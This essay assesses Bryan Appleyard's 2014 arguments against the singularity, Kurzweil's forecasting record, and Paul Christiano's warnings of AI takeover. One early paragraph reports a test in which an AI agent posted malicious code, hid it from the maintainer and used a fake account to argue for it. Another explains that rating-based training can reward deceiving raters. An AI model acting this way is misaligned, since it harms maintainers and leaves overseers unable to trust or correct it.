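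In The Spectator, Appleyard lists the benefits the machine will bring, then adds, "Or it will kill us." He explains that it may be an Old Testament god. His comparison with religion therefore covers people who dread superintelligence as well as people who long for it, which weakens the comparison. At most, the likeness could show wishful thinking, and nobody wishes to be killed. Fear can distort judgement too, but a comparison that fits hope and dread equally well does little to distinguish a good forecast from a bad one.

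Paul Christiano gave a warning of this kind in Toronto in November 2026. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training AI models, and had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports him saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems would be in charge on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes this definition, along with his estimate that the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent.

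Christiano's reasons are technical. In the method he helped to invent, developers adjust a model to earn higher ratings from people who judge its answers. A misleading answer that pleases the rater scores as well as an honest one, so high scores do not show that a model is pursuing the goals its developers intended. The problem grows as models become harder for people to check. Christiano gave the example of a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran earlier in 2026 on an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the human maintainer got in the way, it hid what it had done and created a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable. Christiano also told Patel that AI companies have weak security, so a company that delayed a dangerous system might have it stolen.

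One deceptive agent falls far short of a takeover, and the coin-flip estimate is Christiano's judgement, not a calculation. But each part of his argument can be examined without reference to anyone's hopes, and the argument lacks most of the features Appleyard lists, including a chosen group and an escape from death. In *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano tells his audience that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most of them. He also thinks people can reduce the danger by slowing down, whereas preachers present the Rapture as something people cannot prevent.

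A more recent version of the religious comparison applies to people who warn about superintelligence as well as those who make promises about it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, says the "loudest prophets" of superintelligence are the people building it, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. In O'Sullivan's account, they want power rather than the comfort that Appleyard's believers seek. By talking about a future catastrophe, they present themselves as humanity's indispensable guardians and draw attention away from present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers.

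That is a reasonable suspicion about an executive who asks for vast investment and little regulation, but it fits Christiano less well. When he joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to make the risk acceptable. He also wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their research secure. Even if his motives were worse, a model could earn high ratings by deceiving the people who rate it.

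## The argument that the forecasts will fail

The comparison with religion might explain why people believe in the singularity without good reason, but Appleyard still had to show that their reasons are bad. He tried to in the same two essays of 2014. He argued that forecasters like Kurzweil have a terrible record, that their idea of accelerating progress rests on computer chips, which may stop improving, and that faster chips wouldn't lead to a thinking machine anyway.

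### The forecasters' record

"Futurologists are almost always wrong," Appleyard wrote in the New Statesman, and named five. Herman Kahn was a Cold War strategist who turned to popular forecasting, and the critic Clive James called any futurologist's failed prediction a "Hermie" after him. Alvin Toffler warned in *Future Shock* (1970) that rapid technological change would bring psychological breakdown and social paralysis. Paul Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky are more relevant because they were leading AI researchers forecasting their own field. Simon said that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can. In 1967 Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be largely solved "within a generation".

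Appleyard dates Simon's forecast to 1956, which puts its deadline at 1976. The forecast is usually cited to Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which would put the deadline at 1985. The forecast was wrong by decades on either date, so the error does not weaken Appleyard's example.

Appleyard's list of failed forecasts is weaker evidence than he suggests, because people remember these forecasts for having failed, and nobody can work out how often futurologists are wrong without counting their successes too. Appleyard admits that Kahn made so many obvious predictions, such as mobile phones, that quite a few were bound to come true. Sceptics have also made bad forecasts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus suggested in 1965 that computers might be near the limit of their abilities. He was right about several of the difficulties ahead, but computers went on to beat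 the best human players at chess. Appleyard mocks the management theorist Clayton Christensen for predicting in 2007 that the iPhone would fail. Still, Simon's and Minsky's forecasts show that eminent AI researchers can be badly overconfident about dates, which is a good reason not to accept 2029 or 2045 on Kurzweil's authority.

Appleyard's claim in The Spectator that Kurzweil's forecasts have been "more often wrong than right" is easier to check. Kurzweil published dozens of dated predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and graded his own work in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Of 147 predictions for 2009, he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent, and Luu points out in *futurist predictions* that supporters such as the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis have repeated this figure.

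Other people marked him much lower. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the same predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group rated them through Youtopia, a volunteering website. In 2020 another 34 volunteers rated 105 statements that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019.

*Scores for Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, in per cent (rounded)*

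| Who judged | Predictions for | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86 | 12 | 2 |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42 | 11 | 46 |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30 | 13 | 57 |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24 | 10 | 65 |

Kurzweil reached his figure by reading his predictions generously. He had written that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their shirts. He also counted some predictions as "essentially correct" when he thought they were only a few years from coming true, arguing that he had made them for decades rather than years. The nine volunteers also gave him some leeway by accepting anything that had come true by 2011. The New Atlantis reported that Alex Knapp of Forbes had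 also found most of the 2009 predictions wrong, including a forecast of continued economic expansion. Much of the world was in recession that year.

The independent scores support "more often wrong than right", though only narrowly in the case of the nine volunteers, but they don't support "almost always wrong". It is also hard to tell from a percentage how difficult the predictions were. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, so success on an easy prediction offset failure on an ambitious one. Many of the predictions also depend on the same trend in computing, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was far better than chance for forecasts this specific, and called Kurzweil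 an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

A reader who had graded the earlier set of predictions commented under Armstrong's post in 2020 that Kurzweil tended to expect too much change in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Kurzweil thought that carbon nanotube chips would be common by 2019, but manufacturers were still using silicon. He correctly predicted, however, that neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units, would be in wide use by then.

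### Whether progress depends on chips

Appleyard calls the growth in chip power "the only model" for the acceleration Kurzweil describes, and says this growth may not continue. Kurzweil had offered other examples four years earlier. The amount of information a given band of radio spectrum can carry had doubled every 30 months since Marconi's transmissions of 1897. The cost of reading a unit of DNA had halved every year since the human genome project began in 1990.

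Kurzweil also argued that computing could keep improving after chips reached a limit. Each computing technology improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, and he said that engineers look hardest for a replacement when the old technology stops improving. When they could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, they turned to transistors, and later to integrated circuits. By his count, the chips covered by Moore's law were the fifth technology in the series. The earlier replacements are a reason to expect a sixth, but they don't guarantee that engineers will always find one.

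Another argument for acceleration, that machines will improve their own designs, hardly depends on chips, so someone who doubts that chips will keep improving can still take it seriously. The philosopher David Chalmers examined the idea at length in 2010. Cave, in *AI vs IQ*, explains that self-improvement would speed up progress sharply because software needs no rest, can copy itself to work in parallel, and writes code faster than people can type.

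Computing power kept growing in the decade after Appleyard wrote. According to *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a 2024 New Republic review of Kurzweil's latest book, many of his long-range claims about computing power had "landed on dimes", meaning they came true almost exactly. That record doesn't show how much longer the growth will last, so Appleyard was right to be cautious about the long run.

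Spending on AI also bears out an idea that Appleyard raised and then dismissed. He wondered whether futurologists might "enforce rather than merely predict the future" by deciding which projects get money, and concluded that "it can't work". But companies that expect powerful AI buy the hardware needed to build it, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

### From computing power to intelligence

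Appleyard's most important claim was that even if chips kept improving, there was "no reason to think it will lead to real machine intelligence". In the New Statesman he wrote, more strongly, that "we are nowhere near creating a thinking machine".

Appleyard relies on three people. Andrew Blake, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, had said at a Spectator event that there was "no scientific basis for any of this". Blake was well placed to judge, but Appleyard doesn't give Blake's reasons or say exactly which claims he was rejecting. Appleyard also cites Lanier's description of IBM's Watson as a search engine. Even if that was accurate, it described only one machine and didn't show that later ones would be limited in the same way. Finally, he cites the philosopher Colin McGinn, whose review of *How to Create a Mind* showed, according to Appleyard, that Kurzweil knew roughly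 nothing about the subject.

Prospect's *Delusions of a “besotted technophile”* (2013), another hostile review of the book, illustrates the philosophical criticism. Kurzweil thinks that the neocortex, the outer part of the brain associated with thought, consists of modules of about 100 neurons. Each module recognises a pattern, and modules higher up recognise patterns made of simpler ones. He wants engineers to build this arrangement out of much faster electronics. Prospect's reviewer objects that Kurzweil describes clusters of cells as "recognising" and "predicting" things, which are things a whole person does. Kurzweil therefore seems to have explained the mind when he has only described the brain as if it were a person. The reviewer also rejects Kurzweil's view that a machine would be conscious if it spoke convincingly about its experiences, since a machine could then become conscious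 merely by fooling people.

These are serious objections to Kurzweil's theory of mind, but they have little bearing on his forecast of what machines would be able to do. Engineers built capable machines without settling how the neocortex works or what consciousness is. According to The New Republic, programs such as ChatGPT grew out of neural network designs from the 1950s and 1960s, which researchers could not test properly because their computers were too weak. More computing power made these old ideas workable, so it did turn out to be a reason to expect more intelligent machines. Appleyard was right that chips alone were not enough, because these programs also needed better training methods and enormous amounts of text. Kurzweil was wrong to expect that developers would need detailed models of the whole brain.

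By 2025 machines were doing work that few people can do. That year, experimental AI models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. That score was enough for a gold medal.

By December 2026, AI systems were also writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. This is an early form of the process Chalmers described, though people still run the companies.

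Appleyard was wrong to say that nobody was anywhere near a thinking machine. Eleven years after he wrote this, machines were solving mathematical problems that defeat nearly everyone. He could reply that these programs don't think, if by thinking he means having conscious experiences. But then no achievement by a machine could count against him, and his claim would have no bearing on whether Kurzweil's forecasts of machine ability will fail.

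### The new Luddites

Appleyard had come close to seeing this himself. Eight weeks after telling Spectator readers that the singularity was absurd, he wrote in his essay on the new Luddites that very few people could be sure that machines would not take their jobs "in the near future". He suggested that robots might do nursing, drones make deliveries, software do routine legal work, and artificially "intelligent" diagnosers replace family doctors. Defenders of automation said that new and better jobs would appear, as they had in the past, but Appleyard expected any new jobs to consist largely of serving the machines.

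He thought it didn't matter whether machines ever had real intelligence, because they could "almost certainly achieve just enough to do your job", perhaps less well but much more cheaply. He adapted the point from a saying he credits to the Victorian critic John Ruskin, that people who consider only the price are easy prey for anyone selling something worse.

This distinction between doing a job and being intelligent undermines what Appleyard had written in July. If machines can do most jobs without real intelligence, they may also be able to do the job of designing AI systems, which is all Chalmers's argument requires. A machine can improve its successors without feeling anything or understanding what it is doing as a person would. Appleyard ended the essay by saying that people who lose their jobs to machines can at least go down "feeling and thinking – computers can't do either", but that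 claim doesn't help predict what the machines will do next.

Appleyard defended what he called moderate neo-Luddism, a critical scepticism towards the claims of technology companies and the society that produces them. He did not call for people to smash the machines. This position fits a world of powerful machines better than his other 2014 essays do, because it doesn't depend on the technology failing.

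### Merging, uploading and ageing

Kurzweil's success in forecasting machine ability is much weaker evidence for his other forecasts. He expects people to merge with their machines, and his early predictions about the steps towards that have done badly. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) describes a talk from February 2005 in which he said that by 2010 computers would "disappear" into clothing and surroundings, and images written directly onto the retina would provide full-immersion virtual reality. Kurzweil could point to a few specialised displays, but nothing like the everyday technology he had described. The volunteers who judged his predictions for 2019 unanimously rejected five statements, several about virtual reality. One was that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch for the whole body would be widely available. His larger forecast, that machine intelligence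 will work inside the brain, is for the 2030s and 2040s, so it hasn't yet failed.

Kurzweil doesn't expect uploading until the 2040s either. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the book The New Republic was reviewing, he says that finding out how detailed a copy of a brain must be will be a major research project of the next two decades. So researchers don't yet know what they would have to copy, let alone how to copy it. Recent progress in AI is poor evidence that they will find out in time, because developers made that progress without copying anyone's brain.

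The defeat of ageing has the nearest deadline. The New Republic reports that Kurzweil expects people to begin reaching longevity escape velocity this decade. Escape velocity requires life expectancy to rise by a full year for each year that passes. In 2010 Kurzweil wrote that it had risen from 37 to nearly 80 in two hundred years, which is about a fifth of that rate. Even this comparison understates the change needed, since much of the past rise came from saving children rather than from extending old age.

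Kurzweil expects the pace to change because he thinks medicine has become an information technology, now that scientists can read genes and are learning to switch them on and off. He accepts that his law of accelerating returns does not apply to other kinds of technology. When critics asked why razors had not gone from four blades to eight, he answered that shavers were not information technologies, or at least "not (yet)". But medicine is only partly an information technology. Computers can speed up the search for a drug, as DeepMind's AlphaFold does by predicting the shapes of proteins, but doctors still have to wait for patients to grow older to learn whether a treatment has given them decades of extra life. Appleyard's scepticism about medicine has so far held up much better than his scepticism about machine intelligence.

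### What Appleyard has written since

Appleyard has become less dismissive of the singularity. He wrote the preface to *The Singularity*, a collection edited by Uziel Awret that reprints Chalmers's essay with replies to it. Cave calls the preface "brilliant" and reports that Appleyard argues in it that if a singularity did happen, "there is nothing merely human that is worth saying". But Appleyard thought people should engage with the idea anyway, because of its place in the modern imagination and because they were already letting their machines overtake them.

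Appleyard went further after ChatGPT was launched in November 2022. In *Planet of the Algorithms*, a review of essays on the ethics of AI, he wrote that the world then "began to change in ways that are not yet totally definable". At first he had seen the program as little more than a way of producing inaccurate essays. He now asked whether AI meant the end of human dominance or was humanity's greatest triumph, and answered, "The jury is still out." He also wrote that a machine at least as competent as human beings, which he had treated as a fantasy in 2014, would overturn almost every assumption people make about themselves and the future.

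Appleyard has kept the religious comparison in *What will remain of us if the machines take over?*, his review of a book by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. He sees a "quasi-religious intensity" in the faces of coders, gamers and Mark Zuckerberg when they are absorbed in their machines. Lawrence urges people to make sure that machines remain their servants. Appleyard agrees but doubts that they will, because he thinks human folly has no limit, and he warns that "the machine god would be no friend of ours".
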